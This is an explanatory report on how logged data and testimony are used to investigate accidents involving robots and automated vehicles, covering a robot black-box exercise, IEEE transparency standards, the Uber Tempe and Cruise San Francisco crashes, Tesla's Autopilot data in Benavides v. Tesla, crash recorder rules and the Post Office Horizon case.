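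The recorder took 12 values a second and sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop. Six came from the muscle sensors and the resulting commands to the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, an unplanned fault stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

Macrae and a second investigator concluded, with low confidence, that Paul might not have pushed Mike in the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but they could not be sure without the muscle data. They were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all the values had dropped to zero. They were right, as the team had disconnected it as part of the plot. The log therefore supported Paul's account against his manager's. Interviews supplied information that the log could not contain, including the argument, the manager's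 advice and Paul's decision to work alone.

The zeros are weaker evidence of a power failure than the paper suggests when it calls them "clear and unambiguous evidence". According to its own discussion, the debriefing revealed that a string of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The team therefore recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. In a real case, the paramedic's testimony that the exoskeleton was too stiff to move would have helped decide between the two explanations.

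The investigators also struggled to interpret the data and asked for a tool that could plot or replay it. They thought they should have examined the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive yet misleading, because it records only part of what happened.

By the project's own account, all three exercises ended with the right answer about the robot. This shows that a small team can combine a robot's log with testimony in a day. The recorder's contribution is harder to judge, because nobody investigated the same accidents without one.

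### Grading transparency for investigators

While the draft standard describes a device, IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades how transparent an autonomous system is to the people who need to understand it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists five groups of these people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Investigators and lawyers have separate scales, just as aviation keeps learning from accidents separate from assigning blame.

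IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The scale for investigators covers whether they can trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident. A robot that keeps detailed logs but never explains its actions to the patient beside it can score well on this scale and badly on the one for users. Assessors can use the levels to grade an existing system, or a buyer can specify them before a system is built. The hospital could therefore require a particular level for investigators in its contract for delivery robots.

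Levels set in advance give an investigator a fixed standard for judging missing data. If the contract required traceable decisions and the log contains only wheel angles, the maker has broken the contract, whatever happened in room 12. But a high grade doesn't show that the robot behaved well, because a complete log can record a robot breaking its rules.

### Privacy, storage and learned controllers

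A recorder in a home or a hospital room collects images and speech from people who may not know about it. The 2020 paper lists both privacy infringement and missing data logs among the hazards of social robots, and reducing one can increase the other. The draft makes sound and images optional, and overwriting limits how long they last. But the case of room 12 depends on a sound clip. A better compromise might be to encrypt the clips and have an independent body hold the key. The draft leaves this open because, as Winfield says, it covers only the data and its format.

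Storage is only a modest problem. The draft's sample image takes up 307,200 bytes, and the draft doubles that by writing images as hexadecimal text. One image every ten seconds would therefore take up 5.3 GB a day, and a 64 GB memory card would hold 12 days of them. By comparison, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, and some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. Twelve days is plenty for a fall or a collision, but too short for a discrimination complaint.

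A harder objection is that a learned controller may not have reasons that an engineer can write down in the field for decisions and reasons. Logging a neural network's entire internal state would produce a very large file of numbers that nobody could interpret. The best reply is to log the inputs and the exact version of the network, so that an investigator can rerun it and see how its output changes with its input. The draft's default recording rates are too low for this, because a controller that acts ten times a second makes 20 decisions for every motor record, and an investigator can't rerun a decision whose inputs are missing.

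The robot could also explain itself. Webb and colleagues planned to let users ask it "why did you just do that?", but warned against treating its answer as neutral. To answer from its own log, the robot would need to read the recorder, and Winfield and colleagues admit that this would break the rule that data flows only one way. *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would mean for investigations if robots could act as witnesses, giving detailed accounts of their own behaviour and that of people.

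### Who would read it

In 2020, Winfield's team knew of no equivalent for robots of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. A care home in England could report an accident to the health and social care regulator or to the Health and Safety Executive, but the team doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. In many other settings, the injured person could only contact the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result.

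Winfield and colleagues replied that regulators should create robot investigation branches and start by recording all accidents and near misses. Each team would include one of the manufacturer's engineers, because outsiders need help with the data, but an independent investigator would be in charge. Even without a new agency, a hospital could appoint an outside investigator by contract and require the maker to hand over the log, although the investigator could not compel other witnesses to testify.

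By 2026, the transparency standard was further along than the black box. IEEE published the standard in March 2022, and AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists it as free to access and covering care robots. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The black box has working prototypes, but no regulator appears to require it for care or delivery robots, whereas some cars must carry recorders by law. The project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, runs to 2025 and includes no later version of draft 0.1. A maker following that draft still has to choose the checksum function, define the decision codes and decide who may read the data.

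## Two driverless-car crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Driverless cars record far more than the test robots in the last section. After one killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, investigators could reconstruct how its software had classified her at almost every moment in the six seconds before impact. In San Francisco, another driverless car dragged a woman along a street. Its maker had video of the whole event within hours but left the dragging out of its first reports to regulators.

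### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, the operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, based on data from Uber's system:

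| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
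| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

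The car's radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. At that distance, gentle braking of about 1.8 metres per second squared (m/s²) could have stopped the car in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would usually keep to their lanes, so it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

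When the software finally predicted a collision, the situation was an emergency under Uber's rules, meaning that avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. The software then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could brake up to those limits only if that would avoid the crash entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make a crash less severe.

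A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the delay made only a small difference, even though it looks like the worst of these choices. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and kept to Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up so slowly. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up faster, by up to 20 m/s² each second. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

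The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not used it for 19 minutes. A camera facing her had recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Police also obtained records from streaming services, which showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

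### A car that followed its design

Uber's software largely worked as designed and reported no faults during the trip. Investigators could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel, but the delay, the alarm and the lack of hard braking matched the design. If the design counts as the car's ethical schema, the car complied with it. But Arizona law requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian", and the software could not reliably do that because it could not recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks.

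The record therefore shifted attention from the car's conduct to the people who had designed and supervised it. Uber's operator training covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. So Uber knew about this hazard and relied on its operators to deal with it. Yet about five months before the crash, it cut each car's crew from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video of its operators to catch 18 of them breaking its phone rules, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had checked the videos of the operator in the crash.

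Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking when it was driving the car. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In 17 of them, its system would have avoided her, and in the other three it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Uber ran its own simulation and reported that its software from September 2018 would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

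Each company tested its own product, so neither simulation is independent evidence. Volvo's model assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber's engineers had changed their software in response to this crash, so its success on the same case is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one. The simulations still support the narrower conclusion that a different design could have prevented Herzberg's death. The fact that only gentle braking was needed at 350 feet also suggests this.

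The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars any part of its reports from evidence in civil lawsuits for damages over an accident. A court would have to establish the facts from other evidence.

### Why the car in San Francisco moved again

The second crash happened in San Francisco at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal, and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and braked to a stop, then drove forward to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

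Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators after the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car had failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and got its own position wrong. These mistakes led it to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

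According to Fortune (2024), the car labelled the event a side collision and began to pull over without detecting that it was dragging a woman. Pulling over after a scrape with another vehicle makes sense because it clears the road. Cruise's cars would travel up to 100 feet or one full block to find a safe place to stop. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that this one stopped sooner because it detected interference with a tyre. Otherwise it might have dragged her five times as far.

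Cruise also had remote assistants in Arizona who monitored its cars after accidents, but what they saw that evening remains unclear. In an internal interview, one said they had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Another saw the car when it was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either, because one declined an interview and the other did not respond.

### When pulling over is unsafe

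A fail-safe mode is a state that a system enters to keep harm low when something goes wrong. Regulators of driverless cars call it a minimal risk condition. Arizona defines it as a low-risk mode in which a car with no human driver "achieves a reasonably safe state", for example by stopping completely, after a failure leaves it unable to do all of the driving. California defines it as a low-risk condition that a car enters automatically when its driving system fails or when a human driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over.

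Both definitions describe what the car should achieve, but not how it should determine which state is safe. Staying put is right when somebody is under the car, but can be wrong on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station. A fail-safe rule that depends on the type of accident therefore works only if the car identifies the type correctly. In San Francisco, the choice of fail-safe mode depended on the same perception that had just failed. The robots with verified ethical rules had the same weakness, since they picked the right action only for the situation as they perceived it.

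Designers can reduce this dependence. Cruise's car detected the collision but misclassified it. If it had been programmed to stay still after any collision until a person had checked the cameras, it would not have dragged the woman, provided that the person looked carefully. Such a rule would also leave more lanes blocked after minor scrapes. In Tempe, Uber relied on the operator as its fallback, and this failed because she was not watching the road.

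IEEE 7009, a standard published in 2024, sets out methods for developing fail-safe mechanisms and for measuring, on a scale from weak to strong, how well an autonomous system fails safely. To be useful in a case like Cruise's, the measurement would have to include tests where the system misjudges its situation. A car that misjudges collisions would still pass a test in which the tester tells it that it has had a side collision and checks that it pulls over.

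On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detect people underneath or close by. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One injury is too little data to estimate whether the next would come within one million miles or twenty million. If the error was likely to recur whenever someone ended up under a car, the rarity of such accidents was a weak reason to leave the rule in place.

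### What Cruise knew by morning

Cruise gained control of the main evidence quickly. Police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. By 1:30 a.m. the car was back at a Cruise facility. The full 45-second video, with nine camera views, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

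By then some employees had found out in other ways. A contractor had photographed the scene, including a trail of blood along the car's path, and the photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted to an emergency chat channel with 77 members. He had worked out from technical data that the car had moved one or two car lengths after the impact, and when a colleague asked, he said he believed the woman had been underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. During the meeting, West told Vogt and other senior leaders about it.

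Quinn Emanuel could establish this much because Cruise's staff had discussed the crash in writing. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. But the incident database showed only that more than 100 employees had opened it from 5:11 a.m. onwards, not which photographs they had looked at. Such a log can't confirm or refute the statement by Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, that he sat through a meeting about the crash late that morning without knowing about the dragging.

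Senior managers were more worried about the press. Early news stories blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the Nissan, and Cruise had a video that showed otherwise. At 6:45 a.m. its senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change their public statement. Press staff had drafted a sentence saying that the car came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and they kept giving it to reporters after they learned it was false.

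### What Cruise told the authorities

Wood showed the video in briefings that day. The plan was to play all of it, let it "speak for itself" and then answer questions. In several meetings his internet connection was poor, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the regulators or the mayor's office.

| Audience | 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Office asked for nothing more |
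| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Video kept freezing, and once stopped at the impact and did not restart | Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise says it played the full video, with interruptions; DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped | DMV asked for a full video on 10 October |
| CPUC | Cruise staff say it declined an offer to see the video | CPUC requested data on 5 October and Cruise replied on 19 October |
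| City transport agency, police and fire department | Cruise staff say they showed the full video and discussed the dragging | |
| Reporters | Clip that ended around the moment of impact | Cruise stopped sharing video after a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging |

Cruise's staff expected questions at their meeting with NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator. In notes from their preparation, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". When the meeting discussed how rescuers had freed the woman, somebody remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Witnesses disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said this first, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had moved with the woman underneath it.

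The dispute over the DMV meeting is harder to settle. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise probably played the full video, but one Cruise employee who was there agreed with the DMV that it did not. A forensic check of Wood's computer found the 45-second file and more than 20 minutes of screen sharing, but could not determine which video he had played or for how long. Cruise could show second by second what its car had done, but it had no reliable record of what it had shown the DMV. Sending the DMV the file that morning would have prevented much of this dispute.

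Wood and a colleague recalled telling the DMV that the car had gone into a minimal risk condition, although the notes of the meeting don't mention it. Even if the officials heard the term, they could not have inferred from it that a woman had been under the car, because it describes what the manoeuvre is meant to achieve rather than what happened.

Cruise's written reports are better evidence because their wording isn't in dispute. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. On its form, it asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the first report to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging. He submitted it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about two and a half hours after engineers had presented a detailed chart of the car's movements to colleagues. His supervisors had reviewed the draft, but none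 of them raised the dragging. In his second report, on 10 October, he wrote that there were no updates. Cruise did not state in these reports that the car had pulled the woman forward until the third, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

State reporting rules also left a gap. The DMV's collision form for automated cars has space to describe the accident, but Cruise did not file one because it had moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit and understood that the form applied only to companies with a testing permit. On that reading, a company owed the DMV a less detailed account once it had permission to run a driverless service.

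### The investigation and the penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and on 1 December the CPUC ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

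Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and so relied mostly on the memories of Cruise's staff and on documents from the time. Some of the evidence it gathered also suggests otherwise. Two people recalled hearing that a participant in the DMV meeting had been relieved that the officials had not asked about the dragging or noticed it.

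The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm represented both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The omission matters because GM pressed for the third report to NHTSA, and readers can't tell when GM learned about the dragging.

Federal authorities later took a harsher view. In September 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order requiring Cruise to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for its incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums are small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing its permit, which took it off the road in California, probably hurt it much more.

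Since June 2025, NHTSA has given companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Cruise met the one-day deadline, but with an incomplete report. More time can help a company that is still analysing its data, but it would not have fixed that report. Cruise's engineers already knew about the dragging when the paralegal filed it, and the second report, a week later, still left the dragging out. A direct question on the form about whether the car moved after the first impact would probably have helped more, because someone would have had to find out the answer or give a false one.

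### Who held the data and who asked

In both cases the company held the most important data. Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data for the whole trip and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor data. The investigators also had evidence that did not come from Uber. Volvo's own control modules had recorded the seconds around the impact, and the investigators checked that the modules' figures for the car's movements agreed with Uber's. The streaming records came from outside companies. Police also drove the same car towards a stand-in for Herzberg, at night on the same road, and the officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet away.

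Volvo's modules could confirm the car's speed, but they held no data on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigators depended on Uber's log for the most revealing part of the table. The log was damaging to Uber, which makes tampering unlikely, but a company whose log cleared its car would need better proof that nobody had altered it.

In San Francisco, the regulators at first relied on a presentation that Cruise had arranged, and they could ask only about what they had managed to see. The DMV's later request is a better model because it specified the cameras and the start and end of the video, so Cruise could not choose where to cut it. The DMV asked for all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before the car touched the woman until police told the remote assistant to disable the automated driving.

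Other evidence of the dragging existed from the start. That morning, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that outsiders could work out what had happened by comparing footage of the impact with a bystander's video of where the car had stopped. Three days after the crash, the *Forbes* reporter told Cruise that a San Francisco politician, Aaron Peskin, had described the dragging to him. The article appeared on 6 October, so the public could read about the dragging four days before Cruise told NHTSA in writing that it had no updates.

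## Tesla's Autopilot data in court

Nobody doubted that Uber and Cruise had detailed records of their crashes. After a Tesla killed a woman in Florida in 2019, however, the company told her family's lawyers that it had never received the most important file, although the car had sent it within moments of the crash. The dispute over the file became part of *Benavides v. Tesla*, which led to a $243 million verdict that Tesla is still fighting.

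### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed while the driver remains responsible. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

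### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its data into a file called a snapshot. Engineers can turn the snapshot into an augmented video, which shows what the car's software detected and how it planned to respond. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car normally sends the snapshot to Tesla, whose system indexes it by computer ID and trip ID.

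Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot automatically and that Tesla's system confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team suggested that someone had probably deleted the company's copy too. Law360 reported that David Shoemaker, who manages the team, thought somebody had deleted or moved the data by accident, but he couldn't explain how or why. A deletion is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that the data was on its servers all along. The files may have survived while the index entries leading to them disappeared, but the sanctions order doesn't settle this.

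About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other was the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. A technician copied data from the first and told Riso the data was corrupted. He later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching the computer on put the snapshot at risk because startup triggers automatic processes, which can include software updates. Riso testified that he never received the Autopilot data, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

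The family sued in 2021, and in May 2023 the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but neither ID appeared in its indexes, so it concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had already handed over all its log data from the car.

That August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to find out what it contained. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that he would do exactly that if he wanted to destroy evidence. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on terms for him to extract the data. In October he opened a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the stored data, and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and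 the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

### Who controlled the evidence

Tesla had the most to lose, and it controlled the server copy, the software that could read it and the search for it. An outsider could not have tested Tesla's statement that the file didn't exist by examining what Tesla had produced. The confirmation stored in the car disproved that statement. An operator's claim to have no record therefore needs independent checking, just as a log that clears the operator does.

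The police kept the hardware for five years, which saved the case, but they let the maker's technician handle it without an independent expert present. His account of this later turned out to be wrong. Both sides had a chain of custody they could rely on only from the joint inspection of October 2024, five and a half years after the crash. That inspection required a lawsuit, several hearings and court orders.

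Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that after a serious crash, nobody should touch the car's computer until there is a forensic chain of custody. He also described a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the day the owner bought the car. That data may be harder to get in future. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access, and that he couldn't extract the data if a similar crash happened today.

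### What the data showed

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave McGee no audible warning of them and didn't use its emergency brakes. In the video the jury saw, the software detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. If the car had braked at 8 m/s² from the moment it detected the vehicle, it would have stopped just in time. If it had started braking only when it detected the pedestrian, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 32 mph. Both estimates are optimistic because real brakes take time to build up force. The plaintiffs also claimed that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, which would have allowed nearly four seconds.

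The data showed that the emergency brakes had not engaged, but judging whether they should have required knowledge of the car's design. Tesla said its emergency braking was designed only for obstacles in the car's lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, never said conclusively that the brakes should have engaged. The parties also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off emergency braking. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself down and displayed an alert, with no reason given.

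Tesla and the court counted the warnings differently. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, an alert that cruise control would not brake appeared 66 seconds before impact, and McGee received no others after it, but the same order also mentions the alert at 1.65 seconds before impact. Tesla (2025), in its post-trial motion, counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. These accounts are compatible if the audible warning and two of the visual ones came in the nine seconds before the cruise-control alert. If so, the same log can fairly be described as showing five warnings in 75 seconds or almost none in the last minute.

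The car's records of McGee's driving also helped both sides. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the final trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. This history was strong evidence that he ignored warnings, but it also showed that Tesla had recorded his misuse without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot.

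Tesla's written rules were also part of the dispute. The owner's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. Its use on Card Sound Road that night broke those rules, but the manual made the driver responsible for following them, and the software let drivers engage Autosteer there anyway. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs' experts had not shown that it was industry custom for software to restrict where drivers could use such a feature. It also argued that no car in 2019 combined this restriction with the other features they wanted, such as camera-based monitoring of the driver.

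### The verdict and the appeal

The plaintiffs asked the court to punish Tesla for the missing snapshot by entering a default judgment, or at least by treating the car as defective. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to find the data sooner, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld anything or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs for the production and testing of the snapshot and the video.

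In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to CBT News, the jury awarded $329 million in total, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla's share of the remaining damages brought its total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

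Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" with the data but had no reason to hide it, because it proved that McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued from the same video that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. He accused Tesla of deceiving investigators for years. Smith's argument about motive has some force, since the snapshot helped Tesla's case against the driver. But somebody at Tesla may still have found the file awkward in 2019, before anyone had prepared that defence.

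The dispute over the data may have hurt Tesla more than the data did. In its motion, Tesla complained that the judge had ruled the dispute irrelevant to punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs cite it in closing as "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, telling the press that the jury had understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. Cummings was not neutral, and her view is not evidence of what the jurors thought. But a company that loses track of a log should expect a jury to wonder why, even if the judge finds no bad faith.

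A judge can also find bad faith. According to CleanTechnica (2025), a court in a different Florida case against Tesla ruled in October 2025 that the company had wilfully or deliberately disregarded 2023 orders to disclose documents. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages that July.

Judge Bloom upheld the *Benavides* verdict in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals in Atlanta. WLF (2026), a legal group supporting Tesla, argued that the punitive damages exceed Florida's cap and constitutional limits, and that Tesla had followed industry standards. In September, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' reply that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot. In November, Tesla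 again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### The recorders that regulators require

A snapshot is a maker's own file, in a format of its choosing. Regulators have standardised two simpler recorders.

| Recorder | What triggers a record | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (EDR) | A sudden change in speed, typically at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or an airbag firing | Speed, accelerator, braking, seat belts and airbags in the seconds around the crash |
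| Data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) | The system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, detecting a collision or failing seriously | Type of event, its reason where relevant, date, time and software version |

The European Union has required an EDR in all new cars since July 2024. US rules don't require one, but they specify what it must record if a carmaker fits one. The traditional US minimum was five seconds of data before the crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule extending this to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second.

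An EDR could confirm that McGee was doing 62 mph with his foot on the accelerator, but not that the car had detected a pedestrian. It can also fail to record a collision with a pedestrian. When a two-tonne car hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 60 km/h, it slows by only about 2 km/h, far below the change in speed that triggers recording. The UN's EDR regulation partly addresses this with an extra trigger for cars with pedestrian protection devices, such as a pop-up bonnet.

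Under US law, data from a car's event data recorder (EDR) belongs to the car's owner or lessee, who can have it read without the maker's permission. In Europe, the EDR must not store anything that would identify the individual car or its owner, and the law reserves the data for accident research. These limits protect drivers' privacy but make the recorder less useful for settling a claim.

The DSSAD comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive in a motorway lane and let the driver stop watching the road until signalled to take over. If such a car crashes, the record should show whether the system was on, whether it had signalled the driver to take over, and whether the driver had done so. This can usually establish whether the driver or the system was driving. However, the timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, which could leave the order of events unclear when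 they happen close together. In Tempe, Uber's car predicted the collision, delayed braking and sounded its alarm all within the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

DSSAD data cannot show whether the system's choice was right, because it doesn't include what the software detected, what it predicted or which alternatives it rejected. Even with that information, judging the choice would require a standard. In the Miami case, the jury had the snapshot, but the two sides drew opposite conclusions from it. A DSSAD would have helped little there, because under the rules for driver assistance McGee was the driver whether Autopilot was on or off.

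A newer UN draft on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, covers far more than motorway lanes. It would require makers to present a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk), monitor their cars on the road and report safety problems. The draft uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. This would give investigators a standard written before the crash, but two experts could still disagree about whether a careful driver would have braked.

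### When courts trust the computer

Both sides in the Miami case relied on the snapshot, so neither had to prove it was accurate. In Britain, hundreds of people disputed a computer's record in court and lost.

From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults.

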